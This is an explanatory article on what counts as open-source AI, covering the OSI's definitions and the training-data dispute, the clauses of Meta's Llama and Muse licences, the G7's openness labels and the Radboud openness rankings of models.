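# Defining open-source AI: the Open Source Initiative's definition, the Llama licences and open-washing

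## Meta's Llama licences and why the OSI says they are not open source

"Open-source AI" describes AI models that developers publish so that other people can run, study and change them. Developers, researchers and regulators disagree about how much a developer must publish, and on what terms, for a model to count as open source. The best-known dispute concerns Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In July 2023 Meta released a large language model called Llama 2, let almost anyone download it, and announced it as open source. The same month the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the US non-profit that maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, said it was not. The OSI and others call this kind of labelling open-washing, which means claiming credit for openness while withholding what openness requires.

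### Open source and the parts of a model

The OSI dates from 1998, according to The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMa 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog* (2023), and maintains the Open Source Definition, a list of ten criteria for software licences. It reviews licences against these criteria and publishes the names of those that pass, including the MIT licence, Apache 2.0 and the GNU General Public License. To pass, a licence must let anyone read the code, modify it and redistribute it. Point 5 forbids discrimination against persons or groups. Point 6 forbids discrimination against fields of endeavour, so a licence that banned commercial use or use in genetic research would fail.

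The Open Source Initiative (OSI) gives a practical reason for this strictness in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, its July 2023 statement on Llama 2. An open-source licence lets developers decide how and where to use a technology "without the need to engage with another party". The OSI's example is the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, which came to be used in medical devices, aircraft and rockets. If the kernel's licence had prohibited use in risky machinery in the 1990s, it would have prohibited these uses too, and nobody then could have listed the exceptions needed. The OSI cannot make everyone who uses the term "open source" follow its definition, because it holds no trademark on the term and the definition's authority rests on custom.

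A conventional program consists of source code, which people write, and an executable, which a compiler makes from it. A language model has more parts. The weights are the billions of numbers the model learned in training. The inference code loads the weights and runs the model on a user's text. The training code is the software that produced the weights, and the training data is the text, images or other material the model learned from. With only the weights and the inference code, a person can run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further for their own task. Rebuilding the model from scratch, or finding out what it learned from, also requires the training code and data.

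Software licences fit these parts imperfectly. An open-source licence gives permission to do what copyright would otherwise forbid, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all, since a training run produces them rather than an author. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* addresses this uncertainty by licensing Meta's "intellectual property or other rights" and by taking the form of a contract that binds anyone who accepts it or obtains the model. It is also unclear what counts as a model's source code, which the Open Source Definition describes as the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. That could be the weights, because most people who adapt a model fine-tune them, or it could be the data and training code used to produce them. The OSI admitted the difficulty in 2023, when it condemned Meta's licence "even assuming" that the term open source could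 apply to a language model, and it later wrote a separate Open Source AI Definition to deal with it. The OSI could object to Llama 2 before writing that definition because its objections were about who may use the model and for what.

### The Llama 2 licence, clause by clause

Much of the Llama 2 licence is generous. Meta grants a worldwide, royalty-free right to use, copy, distribute and modify the materials, and people who adapt the model own their modifications. The materials include the model code, the trained weights, code for inference, training and fine-tuning, and the documentation, but not the training data. Businesses may use the model commercially, which Meta had not allowed with the first Llama model earlier that year. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that publishes its own open models, applauded the "most permissive license yet" for a Llama model. In the same post, which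 The Decoder reproduced, it accused Meta of spreading misinformation by calling Llama 2 open source.

Section 2 of the licence shuts out Meta's largest rivals. Any company whose products, together with those of its affiliates, had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the release must ask Meta for a separate licence. Meta may refuse "in its sole discretion", and the company has no rights until Meta grants one. Only users in that month count, and Fortune (2023), which reported the clause on launch day, noted that the month was June 2023. A start-up that reached a billion users in 2025 would therefore keep its rights in Llama 2, and a company that exceeded the limit in June 2023 would still need a separate licence even if its user numbers later fell.

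The user limit plainly breaches point 5. In The Register's *Meta's Llama 2 is not open source* (2023), Stephen O'Grady, co-founder of the analyst firm RedMonk, said, "Imagine if Linux was open source unless you worked at Facebook." Karen Sandler, a lawyer who runs the Software Freedom Conservancy, concluded in the same article that the limit makes the licence "non-free and not open source". The clause directly affects perhaps a dozen companies, but it also restricts what others can do with the model. A small firm that improves Llama 2 cannot simply pass the improved model to one of those companies, which would need Meta's permission to use it, unless the model comes inside a finished product for end users.

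Clause 1.b.v forbids a licensee to use the model or its output "to improve any other large language model" apart from Llama 2 and its derivatives. Developers commonly train one model on examples generated by another, strong model. Under the clause, a university group could use Llama 2 this way only if the model being trained was also Llama 2 or a derivative. The OSI based its finding on section 2 and the use policy and did not list this clause. The clause also seems to fail point 6, though, since building language models is a field of endeavour. It also falls under the OSI's general remark that Meta is free to limit the use of Llama for competitive purposes, but that a licence that does so is no longer open source.

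The widest restriction is the Acceptable Use Policy, which section 1 makes part of the agreement. Many of its entries forbid what the law already forbids, such as terrorism, human trafficking, fraud and malware. Others cover lawful work, including military uses, nuclear industries, "regulated/controlled substances" and the operation of critical infrastructure, transport technologies and heavy machinery. The OSI said these restrictions breach point 6 and that work on controlled substances or infrastructure might greatly benefit society. It also objected to the condition that users obey the law, asking what happens when laws conflict or a law is unjust.

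Meta lists the industries under a prohibition on activities "that present a risk of death or bodily harm", so a lawyer could argue that the prohibition doesn't cover software for scheduling repairs at a power station because it presents no such risk. But the prohibition extends to uses "related to" the listed industries, which is vague enough that a careful engineer would check with Meta before starting. An open-source licence is meant to let people use software without having to ask.

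Two smaller terms of the Llama 2 licence drew less notice. A user who sues Meta or anyone else, alleging that Llama 2 or its outputs infringe the user's own intellectual property, loses the licence on the day of filing. A novelist who sued over her copyright, for example, could not go on using the model. Apache 2.0, which the OSI approves, has a similar penalty, but only for patent suits. Meta also calls the model "Meta's proprietary Llama 2" in the licence, although it had announced it as open source.

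### What changed in Llama 3 and Llama 4

Meta revised the licence with each new generation, loosening it in one place and tightening it in another.

| Term | Llama 2 (July 2023) | Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | Llama 4 (April 2025) | Criterion at issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate licence above 700 million monthly users | Yes | Yes | Yes | Point 5 |
| Ban on using outputs to improve other models | Yes | No, but a naming rule | No, but a naming rule | Point 6 |
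| Acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Point 6 |
| No rights in multimodal models for people and firms in the EU | No | No | Yes | Point 5 |

Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License* drops the earlier ban on improving other models. Instead, a developer who trains a model on Llama's outputs and distributes it must begin the model's name with "Llama". This change benefited anyone making synthetic training data. The licence kept the user threshold, and because each licence counts users in the month before its own release, the excluded group can change from version to version. A company that passed 700 million users in 2024 could use Llama 2 without Meta's permission but needed it for Llama 4. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), a line-by-line comparison, shows that the definition of the materials still includes the word "proprietary".

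Meta introduced the European restriction in September 2024 with Llama 3.2, the first Llama release to include multimodal models, which take in images as well as text. The main text of the *Llama 3.2 Community License* kept the threshold and the use policy much as before, and Meta put the restriction in the policy. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* has the same arrangement. Its use policy withholds the rights granted in section 1(a) of the licence, for any multimodal model, from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. A commenter on the Open Source Initiative's forum quoted the restriction alongside section 1(a) to show that Europeans lose permission to use, copy, distribute or modify the model.

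All the Llama 4 models are multimodal, so the exclusion covers the whole family. It exempts end users of products that contain the models. A Parisian company therefore may not build a Llama 4 assistant, though people in Paris may use one built by a Californian company. Meta had told the news site Axios in July 2024 that it would keep multimodal models out of the EU because it found the regulatory environment unpredictable. That may be a sensible commercial reason, but point 5 applies whatever the reason.

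### The findings of 2025

In January 2025 the Free Software Foundation, founded by Richard Stallman in 1985, judged the Llama 3.1 licence against its definition of free software, which consists of four freedoms, including the freedom to run a program for any purpose (freedom 0). Slashdot's news item *FSF* quotes the foundation's verdict that "this is not a free software license and you should not use it". The foundation also objected that the licence gives licensors powers that only elected governments should exercise, through lawmaking. This objection fits the use policy well, because a private company uses the policy to impose rules of conduct by contract on anyone in the world who downloads the model.

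The OSI endorsed the finding in a follow-up post, *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, which named the same failures: freedom 0, point 5 and point 6. By then it had published its Open Source AI Definition, and some critics of that document blamed it for the confusion over Llama. The OSI replied that nobody needs the new definition to judge the Llama 3 licences, because they fail the old one, and that it had objected to Llama 2 before the new definition existed. The argument is sound, because a licence that excludes some users and forbids some uses fails the old definition on both counts, whatever it covers.

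The post is careless in two places. The OSI wrote that all the restrictions of the earlier licences remained, although Meta had dropped the ban on using Llama to improve other models in July 2024. It also said the newer terms exclude "any persons in the European Union" from using the model, but the exclusion applies only to multimodal models and exempts end users. Neither error changes the conclusion that the licence is not open source, but both make the licence sound stricter than it is.

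### Meta's defence of the label

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the fullest case for calling Llama open source in his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which accompanied Llama 3.1. He compared Llama with Linux, which began behind the closed versions of Unix sold by large companies but overtook them because anyone could adapt it cheaply. He argued that developers want to train a model on their own data, run it without sending that data to a supplier, and avoid depending on a company that can change its prices or rules. He acknowledged that Meta benefits too. It loses little by giving models away because its business doesn't depend on selling access to them, and a wide range of Llama tools would protect it from having to build on a competitor's platform, as it had to on Apple's phones. He added that open models are safer because more people can examine them.

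Most of this is true of Llama under its actual licence. A bank that downloads the weights can fine-tune them on its own records and run them in its own building, and Meta cannot raise the price. The difference between Llama's terms and open-source terms may never matter to the great majority of users. The comparison with Linux is weaker. Linux grew partly because large companies contributed to a system that they and their competitors could use on the same terms, and nobody could veto its use. Under the Llama licences, Meta can veto use by its biggest competitors and decides which uses are forbidden.

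Meta responded to the OSI in October 2024, when a spokesperson told The Verge that no single definition of open-source AI exists and that earlier definitions do not encompass the complexity of current models. Meta has a point about source code, which the OSI had conceded a year before, because it is difficult to decide whether the weights or the training data count as a model's source. But the response does little to defend the disputed clauses, since it is not hard to tell whether a licence excludes companies with 700 million users.

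A better defence, at least of the use policy, would be that a capable model can help people do harm in ways that a text editor cannot, so a responsible developer should attach conditions. The BigScience research project reasoned this way in 2022 when it put use restrictions on its language model BLOOM, which it called "open-access".

### Muse Spark Open

In 2026 Meta moved from Llama to a new series of models. The first was Muse Spark, a closed model, which *Life After Llama* described as a pivot away from the open-weights strategy. In August Meta partly returned to that strategy by publishing Muse Glimmer, a small model trained by distillation, meaning that it learned from the larger Muse Spark. Fortune (2026) suggested that Meta might be trying to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. Zuckerberg argued in another essay that American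 developers are at a disadvantage to Chinese rivals in training data and other areas.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* that Meta released Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0. That licence has no user threshold and no list of forbidden uses, so the OSI's complaint under points 5 and 6 does not apply to Glimmer.

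Meta chose differently for the larger model, Muse Spark Open, whose weights it released on 15 October 2026. The model is designed for coding and for agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own). It has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time, and can run on two linked Apple desktop computers. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open-Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta calls it "open-weight", which in everyday use means only that people can download the weights, whatever the licence. The term "open-source" appears once in the announcement, describing somebody else's app that the model helped to modify in a demonstration. Meta says the Muse Model License has "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use the model for free.

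Two days after the release, Lambert (2026) reported in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that a company making more than $20 million a month across its entire business needs a separate licence from Meta to deploy the model. That is about $240 million a year and, by Lambert's account, includes revenue unrelated to AI. Many companies that never came near 700 million users exceed this threshold. Lambert compares the term with those of other developers, who want a share of the income when cloud companies resell access to their models.

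The other conditions resemble Llama's. Products must display "Built with Muse", and users must accept a use policy, which Lambert considers enough to make the model "extremely not open-source" by the standards of the software world. The terms also cover derivatives and the model's outputs, so developers again cannot be sure that they can safely use the model to make synthetic data, a doubt that the Llama 3.1 licence had largely removed. The commercial limit does not apply to internal research or internal applications. Lambert expects many users to ignore the other terms, as almost everyone ignored Llama's "Built with" rule, and expects Meta to pursue only egregious cases. No court has yet tested the licence. Lambert still thinks the licence is a needless risk for Meta, because a company choosing among similar models may prefer one whose terms its lawyers already know.

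Meta launched its best model, Muse Wonder, three days before Muse Spark Open and has kept it closed. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, cited safety and capabilities as the reasons and, according to Constantin, said that "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models". Five weeks earlier, Zuckerberg had told a podcast that it was "quite dangerous" for rival companies to train more advanced models and not release them.

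## The Open Source AI Definition and the dispute over training data

The OSI could reject the Llama licences without deciding what a model's source code is, but it had to decide this to judge other releases. The French company Mistral, for example, published the weights of its language model Mistral 7B under Apache 2.0 but withheld the training data and training code. The OSI wrote its Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) to specify what a developer must publish besides weights. Mistral 7B does not meet it because too much is missing. But a developer can meet the definition without publishing all the training data, and critics have attacked that concession since the first drafts.

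### How the OSI drafted it

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) began work on defining open-source AI in 2022 with podcasts and panel discussions. By its own account, it first proposed to finish in 2025, but partner organisations thought this far too slow because companies were already misusing the term and EU regulators might write their own definition. The board moved the deadline to October 2024. It also required the definition to come with examples of existing systems that met it, which affected how the definition treated data.

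In February 2024 volunteers formed four groups, each studying one system: Llama 2, BLOOM, the computer-vision library OpenCV, and Pythia, a family of language models from EleutherAI. They voted on which components a person needs to use, study, modify and share the system. They rated training code, inference code and weights "required", but training datasets only "maybe required". The OSI set the cutoff just above datasets, so its definition would not require them. It admitted that the cutoff was arbitrary, and chose it to test whether such a definition could admit Pythia, whose dataset faced a legal challenge in the United States, and still exclude Llama.

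Volunteers then checked 13 systems against the drafts. Pythia passed, as did OLMo from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Amber and CrystalCoder from the LLM360 project, and Google's T5. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed under different licences. Llama 2, Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. The results are rough because most reviewers could not find the documentation they needed to finish, three of Pythia's four reviewers worked at EleutherAI, and LLM360 certified itself. The OSI says the results are not certifications, and it will continue to review legal documents rather than individual systems. Developers can therefore claim to meet the definition without an official examination.

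Critics called the voting undemocratic and the selection of volunteers biased. Two of the eight people in the Llama 2 group worked for Meta, though Llama still failed to meet the definition. The OSI later conceded that the pace had sometimes hindered consensus. It published version 1.0 on 28 October 2024.

### What version 1.0 requires

Under the text of the definition, published by the Open Source Initiative, an open-source AI system comes with four freedoms. Anyone may use it for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works and inspect its components, modify it for any purpose, and share it with or without changes. To exercise these freedoms people need the "preferred form to make modifications", a phrase that the OSI adapted from its software definition. For a machine-learning system the preferred form has three parts:

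- Data Information is "sufficiently detailed information about the data used to train the system", enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. The developer must release it under OSI-approved terms.
- Code means the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data. It needs an OSI-approved licence.
- Parameters means the weights and other configuration settings, again under OSI-approved terms.

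The OSI wrote "terms" rather than "licenses" for the parameters because the copyright status of weights is unsettled. The developer must still state explicitly that the weights are freely available to all. The approved terms for Data Information apply to the description of the data, not to the data itself. A developer may also require modified versions to carry the same terms as the original, as some software licences do.

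The same requirements apply to anything called an "open source model" or "open source weights". Weights published under Apache 2.0 without the other required components therefore do not meet the definition.

### Two readings of the data clause

The Data Information clause requires the developer to provide a complete description of all the training data, covering where it came from, how the developer obtained and selected it, and how it was labelled and filtered. The developer must also list all the training data that is publicly available, with where to find it, and all the data obtainable from third parties, including for a fee. The clause does not require the developer to hand over the data itself.

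The Open Source Initiative (OSI) asks for more in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, which includes "all legally shareable data" in the preferred form and sorts training data into four classes. Developers must share open data, which anyone may copy and redistribute. They must say where to get public data, which others can inspect online, and obtainable data, which others can acquire, perhaps by paying. They must also describe in detail any data that cannot be shared, such as personal information. The OSI's *Clarifying Misunderstandings About the Open Source AI Definition* also uses the phrase "all legally shareable data".

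A developer might train a language model on Wikipedia articles, newspaper stories and posts bought from a forum. Under the text of version 1.0, the developer must describe the collection, list the public pages and their addresses, say where to buy the forum posts and publish the filtering code. It does not have to supply any of the pages. Anyone who wants to rebuild the model has to collect them again, and by then some will have changed or disappeared.

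Under the explanatory page, the developer must also share the Wikipedia articles, because their licence permits copying, but still only has to list the newspaper stories. This would greatly help anyone trying to rebuild the system. But the developer would have to sort billions of pages by legal status, which is hard because, as the OSI points out, what counts as public domain differs from country to country. A cautious lawyer could classify many pages as unshareable.

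For a model trained on hospital records, the two readings are nearly the same. The records are neither public nor for sale, so the hospital has nothing to list. It must instead describe which kinds of patients the records cover, how staff collected and labelled them, and what was filtered out. Under the explanatory page, the description must be detailed enough that another hospital could create a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. The readings differ only if the hospital could lawfully publish some records, for instance because patients had agreed. In that case the explanatory page would require the hospital to publish them, although the text would not.

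The OSI has used both readings. Its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) describes the requirement as the complete training data, or detailed information when distribution isn't possible. In 2026, the OSI said that a G7 document differs from the OSAID because the document allows data to be withheld only when sharing is impossible. That comparison makes sense only on the looser reading, which also fits the definition's wording better. A company that wanted to withhold its data would rely on that wording.

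### Objections to leaving out the data

In May 2024 Julia Ferraioli argued for a stricter rule in *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a message on the OSI's forum that the open-source team at Amazon Web Services also signed. She wanted developers to publish their original training datasets. Those who could not would have to provide synthetic data (artificial data that stands in for the original) and justify what they withheld. The OSI's *Open Source AI Definition* update that week summarised her premise that data is to an AI system what source code is to a program.

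Stefano Maffulli, then the OSI's executive director, answered in Ferraioli's thread that the law treats data differently from code. Copyright and privacy laws often forbid developers to distribute data that they were free to train on. His main example was Pythia, one of the best-documented models. EleutherAI had trained it on the Pile, a public dataset whose host took it down after a copyright complaint. If the definition required the data, Pythia could have stopped qualifying when the Pile was taken down, even though the model had not changed. Ferraioli accepted that Pythia would not qualify, because its data carried no licence. Another participant argued that losing necessary source code would also put a software project in serious trouble.

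The OSI developed the legal argument in its 2025 report. An exception in EU copyright law lets developers train on copyrighted works but gives them no right to redistribute those works. Patients may let a hospital train a medical model on their records but refuse to have the records published. Large datasets also contain some copyrighted material by accident, and the OSI does not want a model to lose its open-source status when that material is discovered. If the definition required all the data, the OSI argues, open-source AI would be limited to the few systems that developers can train on open data alone, while their closed competitors used everything.

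These are good reasons to excuse a developer from publishing data it is not allowed to share, but version 1.0 also excuses it from publishing data it is allowed to share, which they do not justify. Ferraioli's proposal also had an exception for data that developers could not release, so the two sides were closer than the tone of the thread suggests. They disagreed about who should have to justify withholding data.

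Ferraioli also objected to the wording of the draft, which called for enough information to recreate an equivalent system "using the same or similar data". Maffulli said the OSI had kept the wording vague on purpose so that it would still apply as technology changed. Ferraioli replied that people would disagree about who counts as a skilled person and which systems are substantially equivalent. She wanted developers to disclose the date they retrieved each web page, because an address alone does not identify a version. Citing another participant's example, she also doubted that a model could be open source if it was trained on Reddit posts that everyone else would have to pay for.

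Version 1.0 improved on that draft by spelling out what the description must cover, and it dropped "the same or similar data". It kept the two phrases Ferraioli found vague and does not expressly ask for retrieval dates. It also permits training data that must be bought, which the OSI compares to a purchased part in an open hardware design. But anyone can usually buy the part, whereas a dataset's owner may refuse to sell it to a competitor or set a price that only large companies can pay.

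*Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2*, a message to a Debian mailing list, attacked the last draft before the release. Debian is a volunteer-run Linux distribution whose guidelines were the basis of the Open Source Definition. The message's author, who had drafted an unofficial Debian policy on machine learning six years earlier, argued that hidden data protects a monopoly. A user can remove advertisements from ordinary open-source software by deleting the code for them and recompiling the program, but if a model trained on secret data starts inserting advertisements into its answers, only the original developer can trace the fault to its source. The author calls such models "ToxicCandy".

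The OSI's general answer is that practitioners usually change a model by fine-tuning its weights rather than by editing its training data. It adds that anyone who distrusts the undisclosed data can use the published code to train a new model without it. Fine-tuning might well suppress the advertisements, but it would not show why the model had produced them or whether they would come back in another form. Retraining a large model costs more than most users can afford.

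The OSI's answer is weaker for the freedom to study. It concedes in its FAQ that training data is important for studying modern systems, but it derives its list of components from what people need to modify them. One participant in Ferraioli's thread cited *What's In My Big Data?*, which found questions from well-known benchmarks in open training datasets. A model trained on such data may score well on those benchmarks because the questions were in its training data. Outsiders can check for this only if they can search the data, and even an honest description of the data is unlikely to mention benchmark questions that the developer hasn't noticed.

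A year after the release, two prominent critics told FOSS Force, a free-software news site, that they had not changed their minds. Amanda Brock, who runs the advocacy group OpenUK and once sat on the OSI's board, said the existing Open Source Definition was enough and that a second one undermined it. She had just seen a Meta-sponsored report with its own definitions of both open-source AI and open-source software. Brock would rather assess software, data and weights separately, and add a definition for models only where the existing ones leave a gap. The OSI's answer is that nobody could say what the old definition's "preferred form" was for an AI system before the drafting.

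Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, complained that a definition for AI had not reduced open-washing as people had hoped. A year later, he said, open-washing was still the problem, and most AI companies had not accepted the OSI's authority. The OSI's 2025 report also says that many people still use "open source AI" to mean open weights only. But it adds that some developers had begun to release more of their training code, and it cites new open datasets such as EleutherAI's Common Pile. Perens is right that the definition had not stopped open-washing, though Meta's labelling of Llama 2 shows that the practice began before the definition.

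### Rebuilding from a description

The definition assumes that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system from Data Information, code and weights. A participant in the 2024 debate proposed that some organisation test this by trying to rebuild any system that people call open source. Maffulli did not expect this to happen. He wrote in Ferraioli's thread that retraining costs a great deal and never yields an identical system, so people retrain models to improve them, not to check them. Ferraioli answered that being able to rebuild a system matters even if nobody is doing it yet, and that a faithful rebuild should at least give statistically similar results.

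Neither side could name a system that anyone had rebuilt from Data Information alone. The closest case in the thread was RedPajama, an attempt to replicate Llama. It hardly tests the OSI's rule, because Meta had disclosed far too little about Llama's data to comply. Rebuilding OLMo would not test the rule either, since Ai2 publishes the data itself. A test needs a developer who has withheld data but described it thoroughly, and a second team with the money to train a model from the description. It also needs an agreed way to measure whether the two models are equivalent, which version 1.0 does not supply. A second hospital that followed the first one's description would get the same kind of model, but it would have learned from different patients and might make different mistakes. The OSI adopted the rule on the judgement of the people it consulted, without a demonstration that it works.

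### The G7's four labels

On 29 May 2026 the digital and technology ministers of the G7, meeting in Paris, approved a set of four labels for open AI, which the OSI had helped to draft over three months. The G7 (2026) calls the set a "non-binding reference", so no company has to use the labels. Each label is for models whose developer releases the weights, and the code needed to run them, free of charge. The labels differ in the licence and in what else the developer publishes.

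| G7 label | Licence | Training code | Training data | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Open source | Published | Published in full | OLMo |
| Open Source AI | Open source | Published | Published unless sharing is legally or technically impossible | A medical model with confidential patient records |
| Open Weights AI | Open source | Not required | Not required | Mistral 7B |
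| Weights Available AI | Restricts use | Not required | Not required | Muse Spark Open |

The examples apply the G7's wording to each release, but the ministers themselves classified no models. OLMo belongs at the top because Ai2 publishes its training dataset, Dolma, and in 2024 replaced the dataset's restrictive licence with one that mainly requires attribution. A participant in the forum debate objected that Dolma contains web text whose licences nobody had checked. If the G7 label requires clear rights to every page, OLMo may not qualify, and perhaps no model trained on a general collection of web pages does.

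Under the G7's definitions, Mistral 7B is "Open Weights AI" because its Apache 2.0 licence imposes no use restrictions but Mistral withheld the training data. Muse Spark Open is "Weights Available AI" because Meta's licence limits commercial use, and the Llama models are in the same category for similar reasons. Meta calls Muse Spark Open "open-weight", but this everyday term does not mean the same as the G7's "Open Weights AI".

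The G7 adopted the OSI's idea of Data Information almost word for word for "Open Source AI", but made it a fallback. A developer may describe data instead of sharing it only when sharing is legally or technically impossible. In the web-text example, the developer would have to share the Wikipedia articles but could withhold the newspaper stories. This is close to the OSI's explanatory page and stricter than the text of version 1.0. The wording is still open to dispute, because the G7 does not define technical impossibility and a company can make sharing legally impossible by agreeing with a publisher not to pass on its articles.

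The OSI says the G7's criteria for open-source AI broadly follow its own. The analyst firm RedMonk thinks the G7 ministers implicitly reject existing definitions by calling the meaning of open-source AI "contested". Both views have some merit. The ministers borrowed the OSI's components and pointed to its list of licences, but they also described openness as a spectrum, while the OSI had always insisted that a system is either open source or not.

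### The review of version 1.0

The OSI has planned to revise the definition since its release. Its *Members Newsletter* announced in November 2024 that the board would set up a committee to work out how to update the definition. A 2025 All Things Open talk, *12 Months After OSAID v.1*, promised news of recommendations to the board "toward an updated version".

In autumn 2026 the OSI started a series of small meetings. Its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) describes them as a chance to discuss the definition's future and its use in practice. The OSI held the first after a conference in Raleigh, North Carolina, where it had scheduled a day of discussion for 21 October, and planned another for Barcelona six days later. The meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. That may help company lawyers speak frankly about data, but unlike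 in the 2024 public forum, outsiders cannot see who argued for which change. On 1 December 2026 the OSI's *ATO 2026* (2026) page still linked to version 1.0 as the definition.

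## The Liesenfeld–Dingemanse rankings: measuring openness by degree

Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, language scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands, rank AI models by how open they are, whereas the OSI asks whether a model meets its definition. Liesenfeld told Gibney (2024), in *Not all ‘open source’ AI models are actually open*, that the pair wanted to spare other scientists the traps the two of them had fallen into when choosing models for teaching and research.

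### The 2023 index

Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse (2023) published the first ranking in July 2023 in *Opening up ChatGPT*, comparing 15 projects that offered an open alternative to ChatGPT. They saw a practical risk in closed services. Early that year, OpenAI had withdrawn its programming model Codex with three days' notice, which made the results of at least 100 research papers hard to reproduce.

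The team judged each project on 13 features, including its code, data, weights, licence and scientific papers. The two most open were BLOOMZ, the instruction-following version of BigScience's BLOOM, and Open Assistant, which the non-profit LAION built on crowd-sourced human feedback. Several others were less open than they first seemed, and many of those merely passed users' questions to a closed model. At best half of the projects shared the data from the last stage of training, in which a model learns from human feedback to follow instructions, and none had a peer-reviewed paper.

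Some projects had also inherited legal problems from the material they built on. The developer of the Falcon models advertised them for commercial use, although it had trained them partly on Baize, a dataset released for research only.

### Scoring a model on 14 dimensions

In *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024), Liesenfeld and Dingemanse added a fourteenth dimension, the model card, a standard summary of how a model works and how well it performs. Anyone may propose rating a dimension "open", "partial" or "closed", with a link to the evidence, and an expert reviews the proposal before publication. Only material from the model's developer counts as evidence. An open dimension earns 1 point, a partial one 0.5 and a closed one 0. Models are ranked by their total out of 14, so every dimension has the same weight.

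The paper illustrates the method with BLOOMZ and Llama 2, which scored 12 and 3.

| Group | Dimension | BLOOMZ | Llama 2 | Reason for Llama 2's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Source code | 1 | 0 | Meta shares only scripts for running the model |
| Availability | Base model's training data | 1 | 0 | Meta says only that it is a new mix from public sources |
| Availability | Base model's weights | 1 | 0.5 | Users must fill in a consent form |
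| Availability | Fine-tuning data | 1 | 0 | Meta withholds over a million human comparisons |
| Availability | Fine-tuned weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | Users must request access |
| Documentation | Code | 1 | 0 | There is no source code to document |
| Documentation | Architecture | 1 | 0.5 | Details are thin and scattered |
| Documentation | Preprint | 1 | 0.5 | It is vague about data and fine-tuning |
| Documentation | Peer-reviewed paper | 1 | 0 | None known |
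| Documentation | Model card | 1 | 0.5 | It has minimal detail and nothing on training data |
| Documentation | Data sheet (a standard description of a dataset) | 1 | 0 | None |
| Access | Installable software package | 0 | 0 | None |
| Access | API (a way for other programs to use the model online) | 1 | 0.5 | Users must sign up |
| Access | Licence | 0.5 | 0 | Meta wrote its own |

Llama 2 lost three points because Meta withheld its data and did not document it, and only one for its licence. If Meta had released the model under Apache 2.0, the score would have risen from 3 to 4, or to 5 if Meta had also stopped requiring forms for access to the weights. The restrictions that the OSI considers decisive therefore make little difference to the ranking. BigScience also restricted the use of BLOOMZ by releasing its weights under a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL), which forbids a list of harmful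 uses. BLOOMZ lost half a point for the licence, although the licence alone would make it fail the OSI's definition.

### The 2024 survey

The 2024 paper covered 40 text generators and six image generators that their developers called open. Ai2's OLMo, BLOOMZ and LLM360's AmberChat were the most open text models. Roughly the bottom third offered little besides weights, and some were barely more open than ChatGPT, which the paper included for comparison. Models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral placed in the lower ranks. Dingemanse told Gibney that the surprise was the small developers "with relatively few resources, that go the extra mile".

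Training data was much less open than weights. When the ranking had grown to 45 text models, 24 had fully open base weights and only four had closed ones. For the base model's training data, 10 were open, 11 partial and 24 closed. The true position may be worse, because Liesenfeld and Dingemanse admit that they were "only scraping the surface" on data. Developers combine and edit huge collections in ways that outsiders can hardly retrace. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse even write that developers of the most open models only describe their data instead of sharing it, which is too harsh on OLMo, since Ai2 publishes the dataset.

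For image generators, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse replaced the two fine-tuning dimensions with watermarking and the filtering of users' prompts. A developer earned the points by documenting what it did, even if it used no watermark. Stable Diffusion was far more open than the other five generators. Researchers could inspect the image collection behind it, and they found pornography, misogyny and possible copyright violations. Developers that hide their data avoid such audits, which gives them a strong reason to keep hiding it.

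Google told Gibney that it was careful to call its Gemma models "open" rather than "open source", and that existing open-source concepts don't always fit AI. Microsoft also said it tried to be precise about what it made available. Meta did not comment.

### The European Open Source AI Index

In February 2025 Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) launched a larger successor, the European Open Source AI Index, which also covers models for code, video and audio. By 27 August 2026 the index listed 123 models and model families. The highest-ranked were YuLan (from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence in China), the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus, BLOOMZ and OLMo. Llama 4 ranked 86th and Mistral Large 3 96th.

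OLMo ranks high in the European Open Source AI Index because Ai2 published its training code, the data for both stages of training, data sheets for that data, and a preprint that the index's reviewers call impressively detailed.

Lumo, a chatbot from the Swiss privacy company Proton, has ranked last in the European Open Source AI Index since August 2025, when Dingemanse (2025) called it the least open "open" assistant the index had ever included. Proton had advertised Lumo as fully open source but, according to the index's *Lumo AI* entry, had disclosed nothing that would earn credit on any of the 14 dimensions. Proton answered that Lumo is not a model but a service that uses open models, including OLMo. Dingemanse replied that the only open code he could find was for the mobile and web apps, and that Proton kept secret how it chose which model answered a question. Proton's objection to being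 ranked as a model is reasonable, and Dingemanse conceded that Lumo might not be enough of a unified system to belong in the index. But this doesn't justify the advertising, because users who read "fully open source" would expect to see more than the app's code.

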